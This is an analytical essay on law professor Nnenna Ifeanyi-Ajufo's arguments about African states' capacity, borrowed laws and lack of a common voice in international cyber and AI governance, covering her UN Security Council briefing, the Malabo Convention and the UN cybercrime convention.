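# Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo on the Global South's Place in International AI Governance

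## Who Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo is and what her argument concerns

Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo is a professor of law and technology at Leeds Law School, part of Leeds Beckett University in England. She studies the law of cyberspace and advises the African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, on cybersecurity and, more recently, on AI. She mainly argues that international standards for digital technology assume skills, institutions and equipment that many African states do not have. She also criticises laws and priorities that come from outside the continent, and African states' failure to agree on a common position when states negotiate the rules.

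Almost all of Ifeanyi-Ajufo's work concerns cyber governance, the rules and institutions for security, crime, data and state conduct in computer networks. In *Cyber governance in Africa is weak*, a 2023 article for general readers, she explained that cyber governance covers oversight, who makes decisions, and cooperation between states. AI governance (the laws, treaties, technical standards and voluntary commitments that direct how people build and use AI) is a small part of her work. Of the 19 publications and lectures on her Leeds Beckett University staff page, *Professor Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*, one has AI in its title, a co-written 2024 chapter on cyber espionage. Readers therefore have to infer most of her view of Africa's place in AI governance from what she has said about networks.

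### Her career and offices

Ifeanyi-Ajufo came to the subject through telecommunications and human rights. In a May 2025 interview, Leeds Beckett University's *LBU Research Voices*, she recalled working for a civil society organisation while studying, and then for a telecoms firm before her master's degree in information technology law. She took the degree at Robert Gordon University in Scotland, according to the author's note in a book she published in 2013, when she was lecturing at Baze University in Abuja, Nigeria. She also taught in Ghana before she moved to Britain. She was a senior lecturer at Swansea University from 2019 and head of law at Buckinghamshire New University from 2022, and took up the Leeds chair in 2023, according to Chatham House's *Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*. She is an associate fellow of the Africa Programme at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. From 2022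 to 2024 she also held a non-residential fellowship in technology and human rights at Harvard's Carr Centre, which published her paper on technology dependence.

Her AU work began in 2019, when she became vice-chair of the African Union Cyber Security Experts Group. The African Union's *Call for Experts* (2018) invited up to 15 volunteers to serve in a personal capacity, with two seats for each of Africa's five regions. Ten of them met in Addis Ababa in December 2019. The African Union (2019) said their tasks included advising the AU Commission, the union's executive arm, and helping it build an African position in international talks on cybersecurity. The experts can recommend such a position, but only governments can adopt it. Because members serve as individuals, Ifeanyi-Ajufo's writing and interviews express her own views, not the AU's.

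GFCE's *Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*, a short biography from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, lists her as African Union (AU) delegate to the committee that negotiated the UN cybercrime convention. She was also AU delegate to the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), a General Assembly forum on how states should behave in cyberspace. She has chaired the Global Forum's working group on cybercrime, and in June 2024 she briefed the UN Security Council.

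These offices place her well to judge the subject, but she is not disinterested. Much of her work outside the university is building up African states' abilities, so she has a professional reason to find those abilities lacking. Leeds Beckett University also lists two grants to her from the British foreign ministry, one of October 2024 for an African framework on peace and security in cyberspace and one of October 2025 for an AU framework to deter cybercrime. In the University of Oxford's *Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*, an interview from about 2023, she complained of "donor superiority", meaning that outside states dictate Africa's digital priorities. A former colonial power paying for AU frameworks looks like an example of this, although the grants alone don't show who chose the subjects.

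### Seats, staff and rule-takers

International rules for AI come from three kinds of forum. In UN processes, member states or experts appointed by the Secretary-General draft resolutions, agreements and reports. At summits, governments invited by the host sign declarations and voluntary commitments, often with companies present, as at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In technical standards bodies, engineers, regulators and company staff write the specifications that manufacturers and testers follow.

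Getting into such a forum can be much easier than making use of it, as in the UN talks on cyberspace. For years states held these talks mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts, with 15 to 25 member countries at a time. In December 2018 the General Assembly set up the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG). Its first round ran from June 2019 to March 2021 and its second was to last until 2025, according to the Media Foundation for West Africa's *Policy brief on African Participation in OEWG* (2022). Every UN member may take part in the OEWG, and the Africa Center for Strategic Studies (2024), a research institution of the US Defense Department, credits African states with helping to bring about this wider access.

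Every African government now had a seat, but to alter the text a government needs somebody to read each draft, ask the ministries at home what a clause would oblige them to do, write better wording, find allies for it, and still be in the job when the clause comes back a year later. A mission with one diplomat for a dozen subjects could attend every session and do none of this. Members of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards, seem to have had the same difficulty in mind in April 2015, when their study group on security created an African regional group. The ITU lists the group's first task as encouraging "active participation" by African administrations, regulators and operators, which suggests that attendance was not enough.

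A rule-taker is a state that applies rules it had little part in writing. Ademola (2026), in *Africa at the Crossroads of Power*, applied the term to AI, writing that Africa must decide whether to be a rule-taker or a rule-maker. The usual remedy is capacity building, which means helping a state gain the skills, institutions, equipment and funds to make and apply rules.

The digital divide underlies the shortage of capacity. It is the gap between people or countries with good access to digital technology and those without it. Definitions differ on whether the divide is only about access. The chapter *The Digital Divide* reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, counts differences in how people use the internet as well as in their opportunity to reach it.

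"Global South" here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific as a political grouping. Ifeanyi-Ajufo speaks mainly about Africa and only occasionally about developing states in general, so her evidence does not by itself cover the rest of the grouping. Others have said similar things about their own regions. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9662nd meeting* (2024), at which she spoke, Guyana's representative said that many developing countries, including Guyana, lacked the resources and expertise to fight cyberthreats.

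### Three claims

Her first claim is that African states lack the capacity to apply global standards. In the Oxford interview she called Africa the least digitalised region in the world and said that governing cyberspace is a challenge "without adequate digital capacity". This claim is hard to test because it is difficult to distinguish states that cannot apply a standard from those that would rather not. When the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity, electronic transactions and personal data, came into force in June 2023, only 15 states had ratified it. Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and South Africa were not among them. Ifeanyi-Ajufo took the reluctance to ratify as a sign that states lacked the capacity to implement the treaty. But these four have some of the continent's larger and better-equipped governments, while Senegal, with a much smaller economy, had ratified. A lack of political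 will seems the likelier explanation for the missing ratifications, even if capacity decides what happens after a state ratifies.

Her second claim is that African states often adopt rules and priorities from outside. She told her Oxford interviewer that many governments copy laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation without the means to carry them out. Copying can be useful, since countries with matching laws find it easier to trade data and to pursue criminals across borders, and a small legal department may do better with a tested text than with one of its own. Her objection applies when the borrowed law needs a regulator, a budget or trained judges that the country lacks, and to that extent the second claim depends on the first. Her complaint that donors set priorities is separate, and would stand even if every borrowed law worked well.

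Ifeanyi-Ajufo's third claim is that African states lack a common voice where rules are negotiated. In January 2022, in EU Cyber Direct's *Net politics in Africa*, she wrote that African governments' views on cybersecurity "are not homogenous" and warned against policies built on each government's own interests. But Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) conceded that Africa had been marginal in global cybersecurity forums, judged that this seemed to have changed, and welcomed a common African position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Ifeanyi-Ajufo herself told the Security Council that Africa was the first region to have such a position. She had said at Oxford that a policy paper "doesn't necessarily equate to consensus", and her claim still holds in a narrower form, since governments that agree on general principles may still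 vote differently on a treaty text.

### The 2013 article on access to technology

The first claim has the longest history. In *Human Rights and Access to Information and Communication Technologies*, Ifeanyi-Ajufo (2013) asked whether access to computers, telephones and the internet is a human right, and concluded that it has become at least a derivative of one. She reasoned that everyone has a right to development and that nobody can now develop without these technologies, so everyone has a claim to them. African states wrote the right to development into the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights in 1981, and the UN General Assembly declared it in 1986. She found further support in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on sharing in scientific advancement and its benefits. No treaty names such access, but she did not see this as a problem because the drafters of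 the older rights could not have foreseen the technology.

Her argument depends mostly on the premise that development requires these technologies. She cited the sociologist Manuel Castells to answer the objection that a poor country needs clinics, schools and electricity first. Castells argued that without an economy based on information technology, a country has little chance of earning the money to meet its other needs. Her own examples are more everyday. A mother in a village in Abia State, Nigeria, should be able to telephone the nearest hospital when her child is sick, and a mechanic beside the highway to the capital should be able to ask whether a supplier has a part before he crosses town to fetch it.

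Some lawyers object that the right to development is too vague for a court to apply. Ifeanyi-Ajufo, following the legal scholar Hestermeyer, replied that judges apply vague notions such as "good faith" all the time. She also pointed to a case in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Nigeria had violated the rights to health and to a clean environment. The case gives her argument only limited support, because the African Charter names those rights but not a right to technology, which has to be inferred from another right.

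She described a human-rights approach as a way to identify the people who hold a right and the parties who must fulfil it, and then to check whether those parties have done so. "Charity is not enough", she wrote. She argued that governments should pass framework laws, require telecoms companies to spend part of their revenue on people without access, put technology into the school curriculum, and repair the electricity supply that all of this depends on. In some circumstances, she thought, governments might have to provide access free.

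In 2013 she took a distinction from the philosopher Herman Tavani, between having a technology and having the knowledge and ability to use it, and applied it to people. Her later claim about capacity in effect applies the same distinction to governments. A state may have a treaty, a data law or a seat in Geneva without being able to use it, much as a villager may have a computer without being able to use it. This parallel is an inference from her earlier and later work, but it shows a weakness in the earlier article, which places the main duty on each state, whatever its resources. If her later claim is right, many of those states cannot fulfil that duty, and richer states would have to owe something too. She cited richer states' duty under the 1986 declaration to cooperate in development, but she proposed partnerships and monitoring, with no binding obligation to pay.

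She had not yet arrived at her second claim in 2013 either. One of her recommendations that year was that a global network of states should coordinate technology policy by issuing guidelines to the governments of developing countries. Ten years later, she was warning about priorities that came from outside.

### Why a record on cyberspace bears on AI

The case for applying her argument to AI is that the same African institutions deal with both cyberspace and AI and have the same shortages in each. The AU's Peace and Security Council, which led the work on the common position on cyberspace, referred to that position when it took up AI on 13 June 2024, according to the *AUPSC COMMUNIQUÉ* from the UN office to the AU (UNOAU). At that meeting it also asked for an advisory group on AI, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance*. Ifeanyi-Ajufo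 has been technical adviser to the resulting group since November 2025. The cybersecurity experts had already linked the two subjects at their first meeting, in 2019, when they declared that Africans "need to articulate our own Philosophy, Ethics, Policy" for both cyberspace and AI. This was a group statement and does not establish what she personally thought about AI at the time.

Other people have since made the capacity argument about AI directly. In *Priorities for Africa*, an April 2026 policy brief, Tombe and Kilungu argue that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms while having limited infrastructure and influence. A Nigerian cybersecurity expert quoted in Ghana News Agency's *Nigerian cyber security expert highlights Africa’s AI shortfall* (2026) says that the continent lacks "implementation muscle" rather than vision, and needs people who can audit AI systems and hold powerful actors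 to account. Neither source is evidence of Ifeanyi-Ajufo's own opinion, but both suggest that her diagnosis applies beyond cybersecurity.

Police and prosecutors with training and a forensic laboratory can do much to enforce a cybercrime law. But to examine a leading AI model, a regulator also needs a lot of computing power and usually the cooperation of a foreign company that controls access to the model.

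## Unequal capacity: the Security Council briefing and the paper on technology dependence

Ifeanyi-Ajufo took her argument about capacity to the UN Security Council on 20 June 2024, in a day-long debate on threats in cyberspace. It was only the Council's second formal meeting on the subject. South Korea, which held the presidency that month, invited her and one other outside expert to speak early in the debate. She spoke about Africa. The other expert was Stéphane Duguin of the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss organisation that gives charities free protection against cyberattacks.

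### The premise of the briefing

According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, Ifeanyi-Ajufo began by saying that cybersecurity "often collides with the realities of developing States". She said African states in particular lacked the skills and infrastructure to keep cyberspace secure "at anticipated standards", and she wanted the Council to consider threats in light of regional and national conditions.

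Under one of the UN's voluntary norms for state conduct online, for example, a state should investigate and stop attacks from its territory on another country's critical infrastructure, such as hospitals or power stations. To do this, the state needs people who can trace the traffic, a law that lets them demand records from an internet provider, and someone to answer when the victim calls. A government with none of these cannot meet the norm, even if it wants to.

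Ifeanyi-Ajufo ended by asking for principles that would "hold all regions and Governments accountable". She seems to have wanted poorer states held to the same standard as others, with more help for the states furthest from meeting it.

She had been more guarded in an academic article of May 2023. In the abstract, which Leeds Beckett University reproduces, she wrote that international standards of cyber governance may have "merely been theoretical" in Africa, and listed limited digital capacity as one reason, along with politics and uncertain governance. In New York she put capacity first, but defined it more broadly, to include "social, economic and political realities" as well as law and equipment. Under that definition even a government's reluctance to act can count as a lack of capacity, so every failure to apply a standard confirms her claim.

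### Kenya's 860 million attacks

She gave the Council four examples. Attackers had disrupted the email system at the AU Commission's headquarters. Kenya had recorded 860 million cyberattacks in 2023. In July of that year, an attack on eCitizen, the Kenyan government's online portal, had cut off more than 5,000 public services. A few months before the debate, Malawi had stopped issuing passports after an attack on its immigration service's network.

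The 860 million figure is the most striking of these and the least reliable. It came from the Communications Authority of Kenya, the telecoms regulator, which hosts the national incident response team. Citizen Digital's *Kenya hit by record 860 million cyber-attacks in 2023* (2023) reported it as a count for "the last 12 months", but a repost under the reporter's name, Musau (2023), is dated 6 October, so the count cannot cover all of 2023. The Communications Authority of Kenya's *Cybersecurity Report* (2024) put the last three months of that year alone at 1.29 billion "cyber threat events", more than ten times the previous quarter's 123 million. The authority attributed the jump partly to its own improved monitoring and partly to badly configured systems. Requests to the authority for digital investigations fell by a tenth over the same three months, to 270.

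The totals also depend on what the authority counts. Techweez (2023), a Kenyan technology news site, reported that the authority's figures for early 2023 include 153.6 million "system vulnerabilities", which are flaws that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has tried. Automated probes can also inflate a count, since one program that tries the same passwords on a thousand machines may set off thousands of alerts. For the last quarter of 2024, the Communications Authority of Kenya (2025) reported over 840 million events, about a third fewer than a year earlier, but it sent out more warnings, 11.5 million, up from 8.1 million.

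The number of attacks Kenya reports, which Ifeanyi-Ajufo used to show how exposed Africa is, partly reflects how well Kenya detects them. Such a count is a poor measure of weakness because it rises when monitoring improves, and a country with no response team might report no attacks at all. Kenya can publish these figures because it has a forensic laboratory and a centre that monitors its networks around the clock. In her Oxford interview, Ifeanyi-Ajufo herself named Kenya as a country that could lead its neighbours.

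The two interrupted services are better evidence, because people went without something they needed. The United Nations' press summary of the debate, *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet, Speakers Tell Security Council*, is unclear about the Kenyan case. In the summary, a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan appears to claim all 860 million attacks, but in the verbatim record Ifeanyi-Ajufo mentioned the group's claim directly after the eCitizen outage.

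But even the outages don't show that a lack of capacity was the cause. Duguin told the same meeting that a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines because of a 2022 attack on satellite internet in Ukraine. If well-equipped countries suffer such attacks too, capacity should make a difference in how soon services come back and whether anyone traces the attackers. Ifeanyi-Ajufo didn't tell the Council either of these things about Kenya or Malawi. The eCitizen outage was also so widespread because Kenya had put thousands of services on one platform, which is a risk of becoming more digital.

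### What she asked of the Council

She asked for capacity building designed for each region, since the gaps differ, and tied to "defined accountability mechanisms". For Africa, her priorities were governance, policymaking, technical tools, infrastructure and research. She also asked for incident response teams in regions that lack them. These specialists contain attacks and restore damaged systems, and they would have 24-hour contact points. Regional centres would help states share information across borders.

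She also asked the Council to find a way to follow cyber threats in every region, possibly by setting up a working group on peace and security in cyberspace. She noted calls for clear guidelines on the use of force and self-defence online, and wanted defined principles and standards for all governments. She did not say who would pay for any of it. Guyana's representative suggested a global fund for training, software and hardware.

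The governments present disagreed about whether the Council should have a larger role. According to the United Nations summary, Russia's representative objected that moving the subject to the Council "automatically excludes all States who are not on the organ". Egypt's representative warned against using the Council as a legislature, and Brazil's preferred the General Assembly. The Gambia, Sierra Leone and Mozambique wanted the Council to do more.

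Russia has its own reasons for keeping cyberattacks off the Council's agenda, but the objection is still a serious problem for Ifeanyi-Ajufo. African states had helped to open the UN's cyber talks to every member, and only three of the Council's fifteen members that year were African. A Council working group might pay closer attention to attacks in Africa while excluding most African governments from its discussions. She could reply that the group would begin by considering recommendations, which binds nobody. But that reply does not cover her request for standards that apply to every government, which is close to what Egypt feared.

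She mentioned AI twice. After describing how disinformation undermines peace in parts of Africa, she said that this was "further being aggravated by the deployment of artificial intelligence". Near the end she named AI as an example of the disruptive technologies now affecting everyone, and added that "we are also becoming more vulnerable". Duguin gave more detail, saying that attackers were using AI to pick targets, search for flaws and write fraudulent messages in bulk. The Kenyan authority has since reported that AI and automation have made such messages more convincing. If AI makes attacks easier, a shortage of defenders matters more, and to that extent her argument also applies to AI. But she proposed no rules for the companies that build AI and did not discuss who should write them.

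### The paper on technology dependence

Eight months before the briefing, Ifeanyi-Ajufo (2023) had written about companies and their duties in *Technology Dependence & Racial Inequality*, a discussion paper that Harvard's Carr Centre published on 25 October. The paper connected racial discrimination through technology with technology dependence, meaning reliance on technology that others design, own and run. She thought scholars had kept the two subjects apart.

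The paper's abstract starts from the observation that the way digital technologies are designed and used harms people of some races. For instance, a face-recognition system trained mostly on pale faces is likely to make more mistakes with dark ones. Many people rely on products from "settings and cultures" that give little thought to including all races, and she suggests this reliance may make racial inequality worse. She argues that technology companies should build human-rights standards, above all equality and non-discrimination, into their products at the design stage. She calls this "human rights by design" and proposes "design thinking" as the way to do it.

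The subtitle begins with "Theorizing", and the abstract presents a theory and reports no new measurements. Ifeanyi-Ajufo herself adds the link between dependence and inequality, and she qualifies it with "perhaps". She was right to be cautious, because inequality can occur without dependence. Black people in the United States live in the country that makes much of this technology, yet the same faulty designs can harm them. Even a Nigerian company could build a voice assistant that understands Yoruba but fails speakers of Tiv, a much smaller language.

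Dependence probably matters more for what happens after a fault appears. Customers in a large, rich market can threaten to buy elsewhere, and their regulator can fine the maker or demand a correction. A small country that buys a finished product from abroad has less leverage and may have nobody able to test the product. This extends her argument beyond the abstract, but it gives dependence a role distinct from that of bad design.

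The paper also places a duty on companies, whereas in 2013 she had placed the main duty on each state, including states too poor to fulfil it. A duty on companies avoids this difficulty, since the maker usually has the money and the engineers. But human-rights treaties bind states, and in general a company has an enforceable duty only where some state's law imposes one. If the maker's home government does not impose it, the governments of the countries that use the product must do so, and they may lack the capacity. The abstract mentions only "digital technologies", so applying the argument to AI is an inference, though an easy one, since AI systems learn from data that their makers choose.

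### Data centres and data localisation

In her Oxford interview, Ifeanyi-Ajufo applied similar thinking to the data centres that hold Africa's data. Folashadé Soulé interviewed her for a series on how African governments negotiate digital partnerships. The interview must have taken place between June and December 2023, since Ifeanyi-Ajufo said the Malabo Convention had already entered into force, which happened that June, and referred to a March 2022 summit as "last year".

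Soulé asked about an estimate that Africa would gain around 700 new data centres over the coming decade. Ifeanyi-Ajufo called the boom a phase of "data capitalism" that reflected the continent's digital dependence, and asked who would benefit most. She said the interest in building them did not necessarily come from the African Union or African initiatives. She worried that leaders might hand national data to companies such as Google, which may fund data centres, without thinking through the consequences. Foreign companies also often ran election systems and kept the data outside Africa. If the new centres served outside interests and did little for African capacity, one could call the result "data colonialism".

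She raised this as a question and cited no specific contract or data centre as evidence. Foreign ownership alone is not enough to answer it. A foreign-owned centre may give local companies faster and cheaper service, train local technicians and bring the data within reach of local courts. It may also send its profits abroad and use electricity that a town needs. Judging a particular centre would require knowing who owns it, who works there, who rents the space and on what terms.

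Data localisation, a rule that certain data must stay on servers inside the country, is one response to these worries. Soulé gave the example of Senegal, which was moving government data back into the country with Chinese support. Ifeanyi-Ajufo commended the ambition but doubted that any African country could localise all its data. Most of the companies and equipment are foreign, many uses of data cross borders, and states must share information to fight cybercrime.

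She also recalled reports that servers in the AU's Chinese-built headquarters had secretly sent data to China. (She dated the affair to 2019, but the reports first appeared in January 2018, and China denied them.) If the reports were true, a server's location may matter little, since the data left from the AU's own building in Addis Ababa. A government that keeps its files at home on equipment it cannot inspect does not gain much control over them. She preferred the narrower approach of localising sensitive government data, such as electoral records, and building up the skills to look after them.

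The distinction between location and control also applies to AI, and computing power is a further difficulty. Training and running large models takes many specialised processors, and a data centre that stores bank records may have none. An estimate of 700 buildings therefore does not show how much AI computing Africa would have, or whether a university or regulator could afford to use it.

### Whether outside help reduces dependence

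Ifeanyi-Ajufo has done a good deal of capacity building. According to Chatham House, she has worked with AU member states on cybersecurity, data governance and electronic evidence, and has helped train judges in several African countries. She has also criticised capacity building. Her December 2022 article for EU Cyber Direct, *International cooperation and cybersecurity in Africa*, reviewed the partners then active on the continent. The EU had projects with the AU and with West African states. Britain had launched a cybersecurity centre with Morocco, France had set up a school in Senegal, and China supplied much of the equipment.

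She thought all this had achieved little. Only about a third of African countries had a national cybersecurity strategy, and research she cited found that about three of those strategies met the minimum criteria for a good one. In her view, this was partly because partners held training sessions without first making sure the infrastructure existed. A police officer may learn to recover evidence from a phone, then return to a station without the software to do it. She warned that unless the two sides had nearly equal capacities, cooperation "may lead instead to digital dependence".

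The poor results do not show that the help was at fault. The British and Moroccan centre had opened only that April, eight months before she wrote, and the EU and AU had agreed their joint programme in February. She also held it against the partners that the Malabo Convention was not yet in force, but it came into force six months after she wrote. She did not consider what African governments would have achieved without the projects.

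In the Oxford interview she complained more specifically that donors dictate priorities. She said the continent has no harmonised approach because many African countries rely on outside states for capacity building. This could happen if, for example, a ministry took a French course, a British strategy and Chinese equipment that did not fit together. She wanted the African Union to put its own money into digital governance. But she also mentioned a regional cybersecurity centre that Togo had agreed to set up with the UN Economic Commission for Africa, and said that funding remained a problem.

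Donors have adopted much of her language. ETTG (2024), a network of European think tanks, advised the EU to base its cybersecurity assistance on African needs, "on equal footing", and to consult local partners about priorities. It added that the EU could not give the African Union direct expertise at the continental level because cybersecurity institutions there were too undeveloped. A lack of capacity can therefore prevent an organisation from receiving help to build it. African and European experts met in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in February 2026 to discuss capacity building among other subjects, according to *Cybersecurity* (2026) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. An EU-backed project and the local university organised the meeting together. This is a more equal arrangement than a course brought in from Brussels, but it does not show who chose the subjects.

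Similar programmes now exist for AI. The UN Development Programme's *Africa Takes Off with AI* describes how Japan's economy ministry is working with the agency and a University of Tokyo laboratory to train African specialists in AI and data science. Japan also promised to support "Africa's own digital priorities". Such training reduces dependence if the graduates teach others and find work at home. If they can practise only on foreign companies' systems, or leave for better pay abroad, their countries may need outside experts as much as before. When she discussed Chinese, American and European money with Soulé, Ifeanyi-Ajufo suggested a related test of whether local people take a significant part in the work or foreign experts lead it.

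Her demand for accountability could make such tests routine, although she applied it mainly to African governments. In the EU Cyber Direct article, she wanted partners to set clear terms at the start, including "a demand for African states to shape a cybersecurity culture" and to form emergency response teams. This is in tension with her objection to donors who dictate, because even a sensible condition is a form of pressure when it comes with money. The two positions are compatible only if African governments choose the goal before donors hold them to it, and she did say that African partners should define their own needs.

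She said less about how African governments could hold a donor to account. They might ask it to publish what it spent and to pay for maintenance as well as the launch. Both sides would also need a better measure of success than the number of people who attended a course. Kenya's experience shows that measuring success is hard even for a well-equipped regulator. The Communications Authority of Kenya says its forensic laboratory had helped investigate 9,442 cybercrimes by the end of 2023, after about seven years of work. The authority credits this work with successful prosecutions but does not say how many.

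## Whose rules Africa adopts: cybercrime treaties and borrowed data laws

In 2018 Ifeanyi-Ajufo found that an African country's data protection bill was "a verbatim copy of the UK Data Protection Act". She used the example in her Oxford interview to criticize governments that copy laws they cannot enforce, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She did not name the country or say what became of the bill. Her story also does not show who copied the UK law, which could have been a hurried ministry lawyer or a foreign consultant.

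A country may adopt foreign rules through imposition, when a more powerful state or a lender makes it do so; through imitation, when officials copy a respected text without checking whether it would work at home; or through choice, when the government compares the options and prefers the foreign one. Ifeanyi-Ajufo does not draw these distinctions, but her complaint that donors dictate Africa's digital priorities comes closest to imposition. The 2018 bill looks like imitation, because a drafter who had thought about local courts and budgets would have changed something.

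No government is forced to follow the GDPR, but one that refuses may find it harder to do business with Europe, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to a foreign country only if it judges that country's protection adequate. In a 2026 dissertation, on which Leeds Beckett University lists Ifeanyi-Ajufo as an editor, A. Odubela argues that the GDPR's reach has led many African countries to adopt rules that look compliant abroad but do not fit the AU's own plans for integration. Many of these countries set similar conditions for sending data abroad, but their institutions and technology for applying them differ widely.

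Even a well-chosen data law needs a regulator with adequate funding. Kenya has an Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, but *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026) reports that a policy brief for the civic group Mzalendo Trust and Oxfam Kenya found gaps in the office's funding. The brief proposes letting the office keep a share of its fines and registration fees. This would make it less dependent on the treasury but would also give it a reason to fine more.

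In a May 2023 article in *Policy Design and Practice*, Ifeanyi-Ajufo wrote that African countries commonly transplant Western laws with little regard for local culture or capabilities. But she also blamed African lawmakers' limited knowledge of the subject. If she is right about that, avoiding foreign models would not help much, because lawmakers who do not understand a bill cannot judge it any better when their own ministry wrote it.

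### The Malabo Convention

The Malabo Convention offers African states a model of their own. The idea dates back to the Oliver Tambo Declaration of 2009, and the first draft was written in 2011. Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024), a presentation on the treaty's history, records consultations in 2012 and 2013, as well as an online petition against the text. AU leaders adopted the convention in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. No other region has combined rules on electronic transactions, personal data and cybersecurity in one treaty. The convention requires governments to uphold the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights when they make cybersecurity laws.

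This breadth may have slowed the treaty's ratification. African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). A government that liked the treaty's rules on crime might still have to rewrite its data law before it could ratify. Ifeanyi-Ajufo wants AU members to ratify, but in her 2023 article she counted this combination of subjects among the treaty's faults.

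The treaty also competed with regional rules within Africa. West African states had agreed a directive on cybercrime in 2011, and southern African states had agreed a model law in 2012. The regional blocs behind these texts are independent of the AU, and Ifeanyi-Ajufo noted that they have no enforceable duty to follow its strategy.

The Malabo Convention took almost nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed. A signature shows only that a government intends to join, while ratification, which often requires a vote in parliament, binds the state. In March 2022, more than 27 African countries endorsed the treaty at a summit in Lomé, Togo, but it was still short of 15 ratifications. After it came into force, Ifeanyi-Ajufo observed in EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* that none of Africa's "power countries" had ratified it. She named Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria,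 South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia, and asked whether the treaty could work for the whole continent without them.

The current number of parties is uncertain. São Tomé and Príncipe became the 16th in February 2024, and the African Union (2024) still listed 16 that July. By then, Nigeria and South Africa had only signed, and the other five large states had not signed. Chatham House also gave 16 in October 2025. Youth Democracy Cohort, a group that argues for ratification, puts the figure at 20 "as of 2026". Even if 20 is right, 35 of the AU's 55 members are not parties.

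Kenya seems to be hesitating more because of the treaty's content than because it lacks capacity. The cabinet approved ratification in 2025, but the National Assembly had yet to approve it in September 2026. Naliaka reports a common belief that Kenyan law is already more modern than the convention. The brief recommends that Kenya join anyway, partly because a party can propose amendments. Until it joins, Kenya has no formal say in improving a treaty that it considers out of date.

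In *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (allAfrica, 2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu puts less weight on ratification than Ifeanyi-Ajufo does, arguing that Africa has enough legal frameworks and needs institutions that can work together under pressure. The article's main evidence is Operation Serengeti 2.0, in which police from 18 African countries and Britain made 1,209 arrests between June and August 2025 and recovered $97.4 million. If only 16 states had ratified the Malabo Convention by then, at least two of the 18 had not ratified it when they took part. But Skweyiya-Gushu accepts that investigators still need lawful powers and admissible evidence, which only legislation or a treaty can supply.

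### The UN cybercrime convention

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 was the first international treaty on cybercrime. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, but countries elsewhere may join the convention by invitation. Thirteen African countries had ratified it by October 2025, according to Chatham House. Most had no part in writing it, which makes them rule-takers, but they joined by choice. Ghana and Senegal have also ratified the Malabo Convention. In her 2023 article, Ifeanyi-Ajufo recommended joining Budapest because it would improve a country's chances of getting legal and technical help, so she does not object to a rule merely because foreigners wrote it.

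Russia wanted a UN treaty instead. Western governments replied that existing agreements were sufficient, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The global reach of the UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Many African governments sided with Russia. In *Africa and the UN Cybercrime Convention Process*, slides for a workshop on cyber diplomacy, Ifeanyi-Ajufo (2024) counted 32 African votes for a Russian-backed resolution of December 2018 that asked for states' views on cybercrime. A year later, about 30 African countries voted to set up a committee to write the treaty.

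Algeria chaired the committee, and Egypt and Nigeria were among the vice-chairs. Twenty-five African states attended its first session in early 2022, and 35 attended the sixth. Ifeanyi-Ajufo wrote in her slides that Africa could take part "on equal terms as other regions". She contrasted this with the limited regional involvement in drafting the Budapest Convention. She also described African involvement in the earlier UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace as minimal. Only nine African countries had sat on the expert groups since 2004. The Open-Ended Working Group was open to every UN member, yet no African country responded when it published proposals in 2020.

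The African Union had only observer status in the cybercrime talks. Ifeanyi-Ajufo said in the Oxford interview that this prevented it from speaking for its members or holding them to account. An African Group tried to present a common view, but Chatham House says the group did not represent the AU's position. African governments are partly responsible for this weakness because they have not given the AU powers comparable to the EU's. The EU could sign the convention in its own name because its members have given it powers over some of the subjects in the treaty.

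The text draws heavily on Europe's Budapest Convention. Ifeanyi-Ajufo noted that EU delegations were guided by the convention and that the wording was similar, and Chatham House says that most of the defining submissions came from Western countries. But the drafters also used provisions from the Malabo Convention and from Arab and post-Soviet agreements, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. African governments also made proposals. Egypt wanted to include blackmail, and Nigeria wanted to include cyberterrorism, cyberstalking and tampering with cash machines. The final treaty mainly covers crimes that require a computer, such as hacking, so it is narrower than either country's own law. But failing to get a broader treaty does not mean they were excluded, since Russia also wanted a longer list of crimes than it got.

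Ifeanyi-Ajufo thought that most African countries leaned towards Russia and China on human rights, for example over the draft article on the subject. She said that Russia "notably spoke on behalf of certain African countries, like Burkina Faso". As an AU delegate she was well placed to hear this, but she did not say at which session Russia did so or what it said. UN delegations often let one country read a statement for several, so Burkina Faso may simply have agreed with the statement.

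She gave reasons for such agreement that do not involve pressure. Russia and China have no colonial past in Africa, Chinese equipment is affordable, and African governments often trade votes. Chatham House had pointed out in 2024 that other African countries see more promise in Western partners.

The General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The United Nations' official list, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, showed 79 signatories in July 2026, 22 of them African. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) puts the total at 96 by 4 December. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three, none from African states.

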